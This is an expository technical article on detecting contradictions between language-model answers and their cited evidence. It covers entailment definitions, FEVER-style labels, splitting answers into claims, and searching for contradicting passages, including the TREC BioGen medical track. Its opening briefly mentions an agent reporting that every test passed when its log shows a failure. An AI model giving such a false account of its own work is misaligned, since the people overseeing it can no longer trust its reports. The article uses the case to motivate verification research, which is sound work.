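# Detecting contradictions between model claims and their supporting evidence

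## What it means for evidence to support or contradict a claim

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, answers questions in prose. Many systems first search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find, so that its answer can include citations. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer can still contradict the sources it cites, even when those sources are real. For example, a model may cite a drug label in support of a dose that the label rules out. An agent, which is a model that can act on a computer as well as write, may report that every test passed when the log shows a failure.

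Detecting such contradictions is a problem in natural language processing and is closely related to fact-checking. A claim is a single factual statement taken from a model's output and checked on its own. The evidence is the set of texts or records that someone has designated as the standard for the check, and a passage is a piece of that evidence. A verifier, usually a second language model or a smaller program trained for the job, compares passages with the claim and judges whether they support or contradict it. The goal is to prevent unflagged contradictions, which are claims that the evidence contradicts but that reach the reader without a warning.

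### Three relations between a passage and a claim

Suppose the evidence consists of one invented notice from a small museum:

> The Aldwick Maritime Museum opens from Tuesday to Sunday and closes on Mondays. Children under twelve enter free.

A model given this notice writes three sentences. The first, "A nine-year-old can visit without buying a ticket", must be true if the notice is true, a relation called entailment. The second, "The museum opens seven days a week", cannot be true if the notice is true, a relation called contradiction. The third, "The museum has a café", could be true or false without conflicting with the notice, which gives no information about a café.

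One statement can entail another without being entailed by it. If every child under twelve enters free, then a nine-year-old does too, but one nine-year-old entering free does not entail that every child under twelve does. Contradiction is symmetric, so if the evidence contradicts a claim, the claim also contradicts the evidence.

In logic, a text entails a sentence only if the sentence holds in every circumstance in which the text holds. Ordinary prose rarely meets that standard, so language researchers adopted a looser one. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a report on one in a series of software competitions, repeats a 2006 definition by Dagan and colleagues, under which one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. This definition allows the reader to draw on common knowledge. In the example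 of the nine-year-old, the reader has to know that nine is less than twelve, and perhaps also has to assume that the museum does not charge separately for a special exhibition, which is open to dispute.

In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) proposed a definition of contradiction suited to software, compiled a typology of contradictions, and argued that a system for detecting them must draw fine-grained distinctions. For example, "The museum opens on Mondays" and "The museum closes on Mondays" differ by a single word, so a program that only measures how similar two sentences are will rate them a close match.

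### From textual entailment to FEVER

The entailment competitions traditionally asked systems only whether one text entailed another. In 2007 the organisers of the third challenge added an optional task with three possible answers, "entails", "contradicts" and "neither". *Contradictions and Justifications* (2008), an analysis of the results, reports that contradictions made up only about 10% of the test cases and that systems had trouble detecting them. A program that never answered "contradicts" would therefore have lost only about ten percentage points of accuracy.

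In these competitions, the organisers supplied both texts. *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification; Thorne et al., 2018) made finding the evidence part of the task. Its dataset contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating a statement or swapping one person for another. In a separate stage, annotators who did not know the original sentence used the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages to label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also had to record the sentences that supported or refuted the claim.

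People do not always agree on these labels. When five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the same study, the researchers reviewed 227 claims themselves and found only four with a wrong label. The more common fault was a correct label based on too little evidence.

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) converted FEVER and several related datasets into examples for judging the citations in model answers. It changed "supported" to "attributable", "refuted" to "contradictory" and "not enough information" to "extrapolatory". A dataset of health claims had separate labels for "unproven" and "mixture", but both became "extrapolatory". Having evidence on both sides is different from having none, so some later schemes classify a claim as supported,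 contradicted, contested or unknown.

### Why silence is not refutation

One of the FEVER claims was "Shakira is Canadian". A Wikipedia sentence describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but Thorne and colleagues advised against marking the claim as refuted on that basis, because people can hold two nationalities. The right label is "not enough info" unless there is a more explicit passage, such as a report that Canada had denied Shakira citizenship.

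Yet in the same paper they treat "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" as refuting the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. Neither this sentence nor the one about Shakira contains an outright denial. The two cases differ because of the background knowledge that a person can belong to two countries but an island cannot be in both Hawaii and Fiji. Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to keep their world knowledge out of the verdict, but taken literally, that advice would call the Kauai example into question too. In practice, many verdicts of contradiction rest on an assumption that two descriptions exclude each other, and a verifier that applies this assumption too readily will mark claims as refuted when the evidence doesn't address them.

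The general principle is called the open-world assumption. A collection of facts is incomplete, so a claim's absence from it does not prove the claim false. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that people routinely break this rule with knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) by treating a missing chain of links as a sign that the claim is false. The survey lists an explicit way to distinguish "refuted" from "unsupported" as an open problem in the field.

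Whether evidence appears to address a claim also depends on how thoroughly someone has searched. For a sample of the FEVER claims, Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia with no suggested time limit. The regular annotators had found about 72% of the evidence the experts found. So when a verifier has no relevant passage, the evidence may not contain one, or the search may have missed it.

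Current models still confuse the labels, and their errors differ between datasets. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared systems across several benchmarks. On AVeriTeC, which adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence, the models predicted "refutes" too often. On ClimateCheck, which pairs claims from social media with evidence from scientific articles, they tended to predict "not enough information" when the articles supported the claim, but in different words. Making a verifier predict "refutes" less often would therefore help on AVeriTeC but would not fix the errors on ClimateCheck.

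### What a two-label check hides

Many checks use only two labels. *TRUE* (2022), a study of methods for evaluating factual consistency, counted FEVER's supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. *AttributionBench* (2024) collapsed several earlier schemes into "attributable" and "not attributable" to give its datasets a common format. Two labels are reasonable for deciding whether a citation supports a claim, since a source that doesn't address the claim fails to support it, just as a contradicting source does. But they don't separate contradicted claims, which need correction, from claims that merely lack support, which need another search or a caveat.

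Merging "refuted" and "undecided" into one "not supported" label can also make a model look far more mistaken than the evidence shows. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked claims from them against Wikipedia and other selected websites. For OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. The merged label would have covered nearly 32% of the claims, and treating that figure as an error rate would have overstated the share of refuted claims by a factor of about 26.

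Even the 1.2% deserves some caution. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 with each label, and labeled only 24 as refuted. The annotator therefore overturned at least nine of the verifier's 33 refutations.

A contradiction is more dangerous when a high support figure hides it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinical tool that splits a recommendation into claims and reports 95% support. According to one claim, a patient's creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) of 22 mL per minute is within the permitted range for the drug apixaban, but the label the tool retrieved sets a minimum of 25. In any such tool, if nineteen of twenty equally weighted claims have support, the figure is 95% whether the evidence omits the twentieth or contradicts it. Koomullil calls this a "silent contradiction", though "unflagged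 contradiction" is clearer because a source that doesn't address a claim can also be called silent. A first step toward fixing the problem is a verifier that reports contradictions separately from missing support.

Three labels are still fairly coarse. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of models that search the web, uses a five-level scale for how faithfully a sentence reflects its citation, because an answer can take a claim from the source but drop a critical qualifier or reverse the meaning. A reversal is usually a plain contradiction, but a lost qualifier is harder to classify. For example, "Children enter free" drops the museum's age limit. The notice entails the sentence for a nine-year-old but doesn't explicitly cover a fifteen-year-old, though most readers would infer that the museum charges at that age. The label then depends largely on whether the checker reads the sentence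 as covering all children. If so, a strict verifier will decide that the notice doesn't address the claim, and a more liberal one will find a contradiction.

### Grounded is not the same as true

Entailment, contradiction and silence are relations between a claim and a text. A claim is grounded when the declared evidence supports it, and true when it describes the world correctly. Suppose the museum began opening on Mondays last spring and nobody updated the notice. The claim "The museum closes on Mondays" is then grounded but false. The claim "The museum opens seven days a week" is true, but a checker is still right to mark it as contradicted, because it compares the claim only with the notice.

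Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves that truth and groundedness are logically independent. In one example, a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia when its evidence covers only the country's population and largest cities. The answer is true but ungrounded, because it came from the model's training. In the opposite example, a document wrongly gives the boiling point of water as 100°C at every altitude. A model that repeats this figure for the summit of Everest, where water boils near 70°C, gives a grounded but false answer.

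One example of each mismatch is enough to prove independence. Grounding is worth checking because, by another part of the same theorem, whether an answer is grounded depends only on the answer and on what the evidence implies, so a checker needs no access to the truth. It can always reach a verdict if the answer contains finitely many facts and some procedure decides, for any fact, whether the evidence implies it. Natural language has no such procedure, so a verifier's judgement is used instead. However, the check inherits every fault in the evidence. As Koomullil points out, a system that retrieves its passages from propaganda will produce well-grounded propaganda.

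Evaluations increasingly score a claim's support in the evidence separately from its correctness. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), models answered questions about places from a written brief, and each claim was judged separately on its source and its correctness. One sample claim got the number of restaurants wrong, although the brief gave it as 79. Another stated a number of transit stations, which the brief didn't mention. A single accuracy score would treat the two errors alike. A brief that covered transit might well have prevented the second error, but a better brief would not have prevented the first, because the model failed to read evidence it already had.

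*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which sets out labels for sentences in summaries, separates ungrounded claims that are fabricated from those that outside knowledge supports. The claim about Canberra is the second kind. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowledge beyond the declared evidence, so a checker confined to that evidence will treat the claim about Canberra and one about an invented café the same way.

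A well-grounded answer is also not necessarily useful. A model that declined every question would make no ungrounded claims. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that answer questions about company documents, notes that a response can be faithful to its evidence and still count as incorrect, for example when it acknowledges missing evidence and does not answer a question that could be answered.

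### The procedure in outline

A program, often another language model, first splits the answer into claims. A search then looks for passages relevant to each claim, including any that count against it. From those passages, a verifier gives the claim a support score and a refutation score, each between 0 and 1, and cut-offs on the two scores determine the claim's status. A release rule uses the statuses of all the claims to determine whether the reader sees the whole answer, a trimmed version or nothing. Before anyone relies on the procedure, its builders test it on answers whose contradictions they already know, and count how many contradicted answers it blocks and how many sound ones it blocks by mistake. Each stage depends on those before it. For example, if the split leaves out a claim about a patient's kidney function, or the search misses the line of the drug label that sets the minimum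 kidney function, even a perfect verifier will miss the contradiction.

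## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

A long answer may contain one contradicted statement among dozens of sound ones, and a single verdict on the whole text would not show which one. Decomposition splits the answer into claims that a verifier can check one at a time. The method in its current form comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure the accuracy of biographies written by language models. According to Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) in *DNDSCORE*, a language model breaks a biography into short factual statements, and a verifier compares each one with a trusted source such as Wikipedia and answers "true" or "false". The FActScore is the percentage of statements that the source supports. Like other two-label checks, it does not separate contradicted statements from unsupported ones.

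### From sentence to claim

Later systems use more elaborate methods to split answers. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft research system that takes a question and its answer and prompts a language model in several steps. It first splits the answer into sentences and attaches some neighbouring sentences to each as context.

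The next step, selection, keeps only what evidence could show to be true or false. Microsoft's blog post about Claimify gives the example "The partnership between John and Jane illustrates the importance of collaboration". Whether the partnership exists can be checked, but the rest is opinion, so the model rewrites the sentence to say only that there is a partnership between John and Jane.

Claimify then looks for ambiguity. To understand "They will update the policy next year", a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy they will update and which year "next year" is. A sentence's grammar can also allow two readings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most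 readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify rewrites the sentence to match. If the context only describes both companies as "environmental pioneers", Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it.

Finally, the model splits each remaining sentence into claims that stand alone. It uses square brackets to mark words it inferred from the context, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", because inferred words are less reliable than those in the answer.

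Refusals were fairly rare in the evaluation, at 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences depending on the model. A refusal avoids testing a claim that the answer may never have made, but it also discards any clear parts of the sentence. In one of Microsoft's examples, an answer said that the U.N. had found that contaminated water made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". It was unclear whether the U.N. or the writer had drawn that lesson, so Claimify discarded the whole sentence, including the finding about illness. A checker built on Claimify should therefore report refused sentences as unchecked.

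Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other splitters on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. The figures below come from tests that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both splitter and judge.

| Splitter | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details that reach a claim | Claims with no harmful loss of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
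| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

Claimify struck the best balance between including checkable details and leaving out everything else, because SAFE and DnD also turned a lot of opinion and advice into claims. For catching contradictions, though, omitting a checkable detail is worse than including an opinion, because a verifier can't find a contradiction in a detail that is missing from the claims. Claimify's claims left out about one checkable detail in eight. DnD omitted fewer, but about 11% of its claims did not follow from the answer.

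The last column comes from a test of how missing context changes the verdict. For each claim, a model writes the fullest version the context allows. The system then searches the web for evidence on both versions and compares the results. Suppose a splitter extracts "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation, and the checker would reject a claim that was correct in context. With Google as the search engine, 5.0% of Claimify's claims failed although the fuller version passed. Another 6.5% passed although the fuller version failed, which is the more dangerous error.

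### How a bad split changes the verdict

Suppose the notice from the invented Aldwick Maritime Museum also lists prices:

> From 1 May 2026, adults pay £9 on weekdays.
>
> From 1 May 2026, adults pay £12 at weekends.

Suppose a model says of a museum, "From 1 May 2026, it charges adults £9 on weekdays." The number, the date and the qualifier "on weekdays" belong to one fact, so a good splitter leaves the sentence whole and only replaces "it" with the museum's name.

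A bad splitter produces "The museum charges adults £9." If the search returns the line about weekends, the verifier will report a contradiction even though the answer was correct. Dropping the date can cause the same error if the evidence includes last year's price list.

Now suppose the notice gives the prices the other way round, £12 on weekdays and £9 at weekends. The model's sentence is false. But the shortened claim looks most like the line about weekends, since both mention £9, and a verifier that receives only that line will find support and miss the contradiction because of the bad split.

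Splitting a group into separate claims can also create an error. In an example from Microsoft, a sentence calls cars and trucks together the largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation. A splitter that writes one claim for cars and another for trucks makes two statements that the sentence does not support. A splitter might also correct a mistake in the answer instead of copying it. Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that the checker will then give a high score to an answer that is still wrong.

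Sometimes each claim is true but the stated relation between them is false. Suppose a museum's director resigned in January and a flood closed the building in March. An answer says, "After a flood closed the museum, its director resigned." A splitter may extract the flood and the resignation, which are both true, but omit their order, which is false. Writing the order of events as a separate claim would solve this.

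That remedy fails when the error isn't in any single word. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of accurate summaries of television episodes and books, altered so that the individual claims stay correct but the overall story is distorted. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions among several language models, notes that losing caveats, conditions or counterevidence can also make the surviving facts misleading, even when much of the content remains. To catch such cases, a checker has to compare the whole account with the evidence as well as check the individual claims.

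### How much context a claim should carry

Smaller claims are easier to judge, but splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson start with "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" and show that a splitter could continue down to "California exists". They left claim size out of their evaluation partly for this reason.

Splitting makes claims smaller, but adding the context needed to check them makes them larger again. Wanner and colleagues use a faulty biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. "He was a director" is a small claim, but it can't be checked without knowing who "he" is. "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director" stands alone, but it combines a true statement about Tarantino's job with a false one about the period. If every claim from the sentence mentions the 1930s, one error counts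 several times. Adding the context before splitting instead repeats the claim that Tarantino is an American filmmaker for later sentences, which inflates the share of supported claims.

The DnDScore method uses a single prompt to produce a short and a fuller version of each claim. The verifier receives both versions, along with the source document, and judges only the short one, using the fuller one as context.

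For the same FActScore biographies, the verifier marked 35.9% of the short claims as supported when it was given them alone, 47.7% of the fuller versions, and 51.6% of the short claims when it was also given the context. Adding the context changed about 17% of the verdicts on short claims, almost always from false to true, so many apparent errors came from how the claims were presented. The rare changes from true to false matter more for safety. For example, "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" was marked true on its own, but false once the context identified the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*.

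The experiment measured how verdicts changed but not how many were right, so the higher score does not prove that DnDScore is more accurate. DnDScore can also leave errors in the fuller version of a claim unchecked. For the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, the fuller version wrongly included another wrestler's name. DnDScore correctly passed the short claim, "He began his wrestling career", but did not check the name. If the name came from the answer, it should be checked as a separate claim.

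*TriQua* (2026) instead stores each fact as a core statement with its qualifiers attached, which would keep "£9" together with "on weekdays". In its tests, VeriScore's claims were the most self-contained but followed from the source less often than other splitters' claims. This result is hard to reconcile with VeriScore's 99.2% in the table above, and suggests that such rankings depend heavily on the texts and the judge.

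### Scoring and training the splitter

Huang proposes three automatic scores for a split. Completeness is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the claims together support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original entails. Semantic entropy measures variety. It groups claims that entail one another and computes −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*), where *P*(*C*) is the share of claims in group *C*. Four unrelated claims score log 4, or about 1.39, while four paraphrases of one claim score 0. A splitter that returns the text unchanged does well on completeness and correctness but scores 0 on entropy.

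Entropy is a poor guide by itself. In Huang's tests, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy, but only 11% of its claims followed from the text. Huang also used the scores as rewards to train splitters. The largest splitter, with 0.78 billion parameters, scored 99.0% on correctness, compared with 94.8% for a general model about forty times its size. The general model scored two points higher on completeness.

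A split can be faithful to the answer and still work poorly with the verifier. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) used the verifier's verdicts to help train an 8-billion-parameter model to split answers. The model first learned from splits written by a 405-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for using the right format, producing claims that the verifier judged accurately, and meeting a checklist, which required, among other things, that each claim keep all necessary qualifiers. The model also had to identify relations such as cause, time and negation before splitting, so that the claims would preserve them.

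Across six test settings, the trained model reached a macro-F1 of 71.8%, an accuracy measure that weights common and rare labels equally. The same model without training scored 69.2%, and the 405-billion-parameter model scored 71.1%. The checklist seems to have mattered, because when the researchers skipped the initial lessons and rewarded only format and accurate verdicts, the model produced fewer, broader claims and did worse than the untrained model on an unfamiliar dataset.

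An ordinary prompt can also split simple material well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to split answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers and judged 409 (99.8%) faithful to the answer. They also found that 13 claims (3.2%) needed outside context and that three claims were missing. The result may not carry over to harder texts, because the sample is small and encyclopedic facts contain fewer conditions and attributions than, say, medical advice.

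### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Good splits do not guarantee better verdicts. Huang tested seven fact-checking programs on whole claims and on claims that the trained splitter had divided. All seven did worse on the divided claims, though for some the loss was tiny. The best program's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. With splits from GPT-4, three improved, three got worse and one stayed the same.

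Huang blames the rule that the original passes only if every part passes. Under that rule, a verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, with independent errors, will reject 34% of sound answers with eight claims (1 − 0.95⁸) and 69% of those with 23. These counts are close to the averages that Magomere and colleagues report for their own splitter and FActScore, respectively. FActScore's splits also included trivial claims, such as that 12 February 2025 is a date.

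Too little splitting has the opposite effect. Magomere and colleagues also tested DyDecomp, a system that learns when to split, on long answers from Microsoft Copilot. It produced fewer than two claims per answer, and it accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. With their own splitter, which produced about 31 claims per answer, the checker accepted 61% of the supported answers and caught 50% of the unsupported ones. The two systems used different verifiers, so the splits may not explain the whole difference, but it is hard to search for the one passage that counts against a broad claim.

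In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the evidence accounts for these mixed results. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims and had annotators label each claim and highlight the sentences that justified the label. A language model then judged whether each rumour was true.

Without splitting, the model's macro-F1 was 56.4%. It rose to 62.7% when the model received each claim with its matched evidence sentences and the correct label. Repeating all the evidence after every claim, still with the correct labels, gave 58.7%, a gain that could be due to chance. With matched evidence but no labels, the score was 54.9%, below the result for unsplit rumours. On MMM-Fact, a larger dataset with neither labels nor matched evidence, splitting lowered the score from 75.5% to 68.8%.

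The favourable result therefore depended on human labels, which a live checker doesn't have. When a model labelled the claims instead, it found only 31% of the false ones, and just 28% of the claims it labelled false were actually false. Splitting an answer into claims cannot compensate for a verifier this weak at recognising contradictions.

Splitting a claim into questions can also lead a model away from the claim itself. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) checked numerical claims by splitting them into yes-or-no questions, and accuracy fell. Some questions concerned side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards them. The system already generated several lines of reasoning for each claim, which covered different aspects of it without any splitting.

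These results support splitting an answer when it contains several separate facts and the search can find a passage for each. A short sentence with one fact and a qualifier is often better left whole. When the choice is unclear, a checker can judge both the whole sentence and its separate claims, and send the case to a person or a stronger model if the judgments differ.

### Signs of a bad split

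Programs can detect some faults with little computation. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a tool that looks for missing names, numbers and dates, among other faults. Its test for missing details accepts a split if each detail appears in at least one claim, so a split of a sentence about Einstein could swap the dates of two events and still pass. The test also doesn't look for words such as "only" or "up to", so qualifiers need a separate check.

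| Sign | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|
| A name, number or date is missing | Search the claims for every such detail in the answer |
| A condition, hedge or attribution is missing | Write the fullest version of the claim and see whether the verdict changes |
| A claim adds to the answer or corrects it | Test whether the original sentence, read in context, entails the claim |
| A claim contains an unexplained "he", "they" or "the policy" | Read the claim without the answer and look for words with no clear reference |
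| One claim makes two separate statements | Use a grammar parser to look for a second subject and verb |
| Several claims repeat one fact | Measure how similar the claims are, or test whether they entail one another |
| "After", "because" or "unless" has disappeared | List the relations in the sentence before splitting and find each one in the claims |
| Part of the answer has no claim | Mark each checkable detail as covered or missing, or rebuild the answer from the claims and compare |
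| A sentence produced no claims | Record whether the splitter found nothing to check or could not settle the meaning |

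## Finding the passages for and against a claim

A verifier can only judge the passages it receives. Suppose a search returns the contradicting passage for 60% of contradicted claims, and the verifier detects 90% of the contradictions in the passages it receives. The checker then catches 54% of the contradicted claims (0.6 × 0.9), and even a perfect verifier would catch only 60%. When the search misses the contradicting passage, the checker will report the claim as supported if the search finds a passage that agrees with it, and otherwise may report it as "unknown".

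### Which texts to search

The builder of a checker has to decide which texts count as evidence, and that choice limits what a verdict can mean.

| Evidence | What the checker can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The pages the answer cites | Whether each citation backs its claim | Contrary passages that the answer left out |
| Everything the system retrieved for the answer | Whether the model ignored or misread a passage it had | Contrary passages that the search never returned |
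| A wider collection, searched afresh | Whether other sources dispute the claim | Contrary passages that the new search also fails to find |

Suppose a model claims that the Aldwick Maritime Museum opens on Sundays, and cites the museum's notice. The notice supports the claim, so a check of the cited page finds nothing wrong. If the system also retrieved a news item about Sunday closures this winter, a check of everything retrieved can find the conflict. If the news item is on a site the system never searched, only a wider search can find it. But a wider search also brings in old and unreliable pages, so a contradiction found there may mean only that the sources disagree.

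### Why similarity search ranks contradictions low

Many search systems turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. They then rank passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, use a small example to explain why this measure can't detect contradiction. Two sentences say in different words that a town had 1,200 residents in 2010, and a third gives the figure as 1,400. If high similarity signalled contradiction, the first two would both have to be close to the third. They would then also be close to each other, so they would be classed as contradictory even though they agree.

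A claim, a sentence that agrees with it and a sentence that contradicts it all have similar vectors, and the agreeing pair is usually closest. Banerjee and Usbeck tested this on real Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. They paraphrased one version of each sentence by translating it into German and back, then used the paraphrase as a search query. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting version above the agreeing one in only 1.2% of 3,932 searches. This does little harm if the verifier reads both versions, but a verifier that reads only the top few results may find only agreeing passages.

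Negation causes similar trouble. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested search models on pairs of documents that differed only by a negation, with one query matching each document. A model had to rank the right document first for both queries, which random guessing would do 25% of the time, and most models did no better. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested newer systems. Language models that read the query and a list of candidate documents together scored highest, but still below people.

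Reading every document this way is too slow for a large collection, so many systems use a fast search to pick candidates and a slower model to examine them. *CLASH* (2026), a study of contradictions between policy documents, starts with 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs. Keeping only the 25 nearest neighbours of each clause leaves about 31,000 pairs, or 2%, for closer checking, so the later stages miss any contradictions in the other 98%.

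Better handling of negation would solve only part of the problem. In Banerjee and Usbeck's test, 61% of the searches involved a changed number and 21% a changed name, while only 1% involved an added or removed negation. Their own method, MOLDCAST, therefore looks for differences in detail of any kind. It describes each text by *n* learned "slots". In slot *c*, a text has a value *v*<sub>c</sub> and a commitment *a*<sub>c</sub> between 0 and 1, which is low if the text has nothing to say there. The clash between a query *q* and a passage *d* is:

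*K*(*q*, *d*) = (1/*n*) Σ *a*<sub>c</sub><sup>q</sup> *a*<sub>c</sub><sup>d</sup> ‖*v*<sub>c</sub><sup>q</sup> − *v*<sub>c</sub><sup>d</sup>‖²

MOLDCAST ranks passages by cosine similarity plus a weighted clash, which favours passages on the same subject with different details. A slot adds to the clash only if both texts specify a value for it and the values differ. On the Wikipedia test, MOLDCAST ranked the contradiction at the top three times as often as *SparseCL* (2024), the earlier method that introduced the task. However, the trained models treated every text as specifying every slot, so the score may not distinguish missing details from conflicting ones as cleanly as the formula suggests.

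Results on older tests of contradiction search are somewhat suspect. GPT-4 wrote the contradictions in two of these tests, and they can be recognised by their style. When Banerjee and Usbeck replaced every query's learned representation with an average one, MOLDCAST kept 79% to 95% of its advantage over cosine similarity. Most of that advantage therefore came from recognising what a contradiction looks like, without comparing it with the query.

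### TREC BioGen: three papers for and three against

In 2025, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, included a search for contradicting evidence in a medical task. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*. Entrants received 40 health questions, 194 answer sentences and some slightly outdated supporting papers. For each sentence, they had to search about 26.8 million abstracts from the PubMed database and return up to three new papers that supported it and up to three that contradicted it. If they found both kinds, they had to list the contradicting papers first.

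A language model scored all the entries on F1, which combines the share of returned papers that are right with the share of right papers that are returned. The best score was 67.74 out of 100 for supporting papers and 15.67 for contradicting ones. Experts also judged 244 abstracts for ten of the questions. By their verdicts, the organisers' own baseline, an ordinary search followed by a medical entailment model, was best at finding contradictions. The experts confirmed only about 8% of the papers it returned as contradictions, and it found at least one confirmed contradiction for about 10% of sentences.

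The scoring may explain part of the gap between support and contradiction. Under the experts' measure, every system scores zero on a sentence that no judged paper contradicts, even if the system correctly returns nothing. Many sentences in a sound medical answer are probably not contradicted by any paper, so the highest possible score may be well below 100.

### A separate search for contradictions

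In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) describe in detail the system that their GE HealthCare team entered in the BioGen task. They had no labelled examples from the task, so they developed the system on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts with claims that the abstracts support or contradict. They used 124 supported claims and 64 contradicted ones.

The final system runs two searches for each answer sentence. Both use BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. To find support, the system takes the top 100 abstracts, and a model trained on PubMed users' clicks picks the best three. To find contradictions, it takes the top 1,000, splits them into sentences and keeps only those that match one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of". It then runs a medical entailment model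 on the remaining sentences and returns the first three that the model labels as contradictions.

The table compares this design with four others. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks. A search scores 1 if the first correct paper is at the top of the list, 0.5 if it is second, and so on.

| Design | Support | Contradiction | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.649 |
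| BM25 combined with embeddings | 0.859 | 0.385 | 0.698 |
| 25 negated versions of each query, with embeddings | 0.988 | 0.023 | 0.660 |
| Embeddings with negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 | 0.779 |
| BM25 with negation filter (final design) | 0.810 | 0.750 | 0.790 |

The designs that were best at finding contradictions were the worst at finding support. Changing how much text the verifier read led to a similar trade-off. When the final design judged whole abstracts instead of single sentences, its support score rose to 0.915 but its contradiction score fell to 0.156.

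In Sahoo and colleagues' table, the filter matters more than word matching, though they blame embeddings for losing the signal of negation. With the filter, embeddings did slightly better than BM25 on contradictions, by about one claim out of 64. Without the filter, BM25 did very badly. The team chose BM25 because it found support better and because embedding all of PubMed would have taken far more memory and computing power.

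The failure of the 25 negated queries is also weak evidence against embeddings, because the formula for ranking their results caused part of it. One claim was that the protein ALDH1 is associated with better breast cancer outcomes, while an abstract linked it to a poor prognosis. The entailment model gave a 99% probability of contradiction when the abstract came first and 0% when the claim came first. Contradiction is symmetric, so the 0% was an error, but the formula averaged the two probabilities, which lowered the paper's score.

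A negation filter could miss the same example, because "poor prognosis" contradicts "better outcomes" without a "no" or a "not". It could also miss a changed dose or date. Such a filter suits medical abstracts, which often report that a treatment had no effect, but it would discard most of the contradictions in the Wikipedia edits.

In the official BioGen results, the system scored 8.57 on contradictions, second among the teams. The experts confirmed only 5% of its contradicting papers, though three of the eight systems they judged had none confirmed. These results are much weaker than the 0.750 on SciFact, although the measures differ. PubMed is about five thousand times larger than SciFact and its writing is more varied, so a design that works on a small, tidy collection needs to be tested again at full size.

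### Matching passages to claims

Once the checker has the right documents, it still has to work out which sentences bear on which claim. The study of Twitter rumours by Akhter and colleagues isolates this step, because the researchers did no searching and used news articles already linked to each rumour and published within two days of the event.

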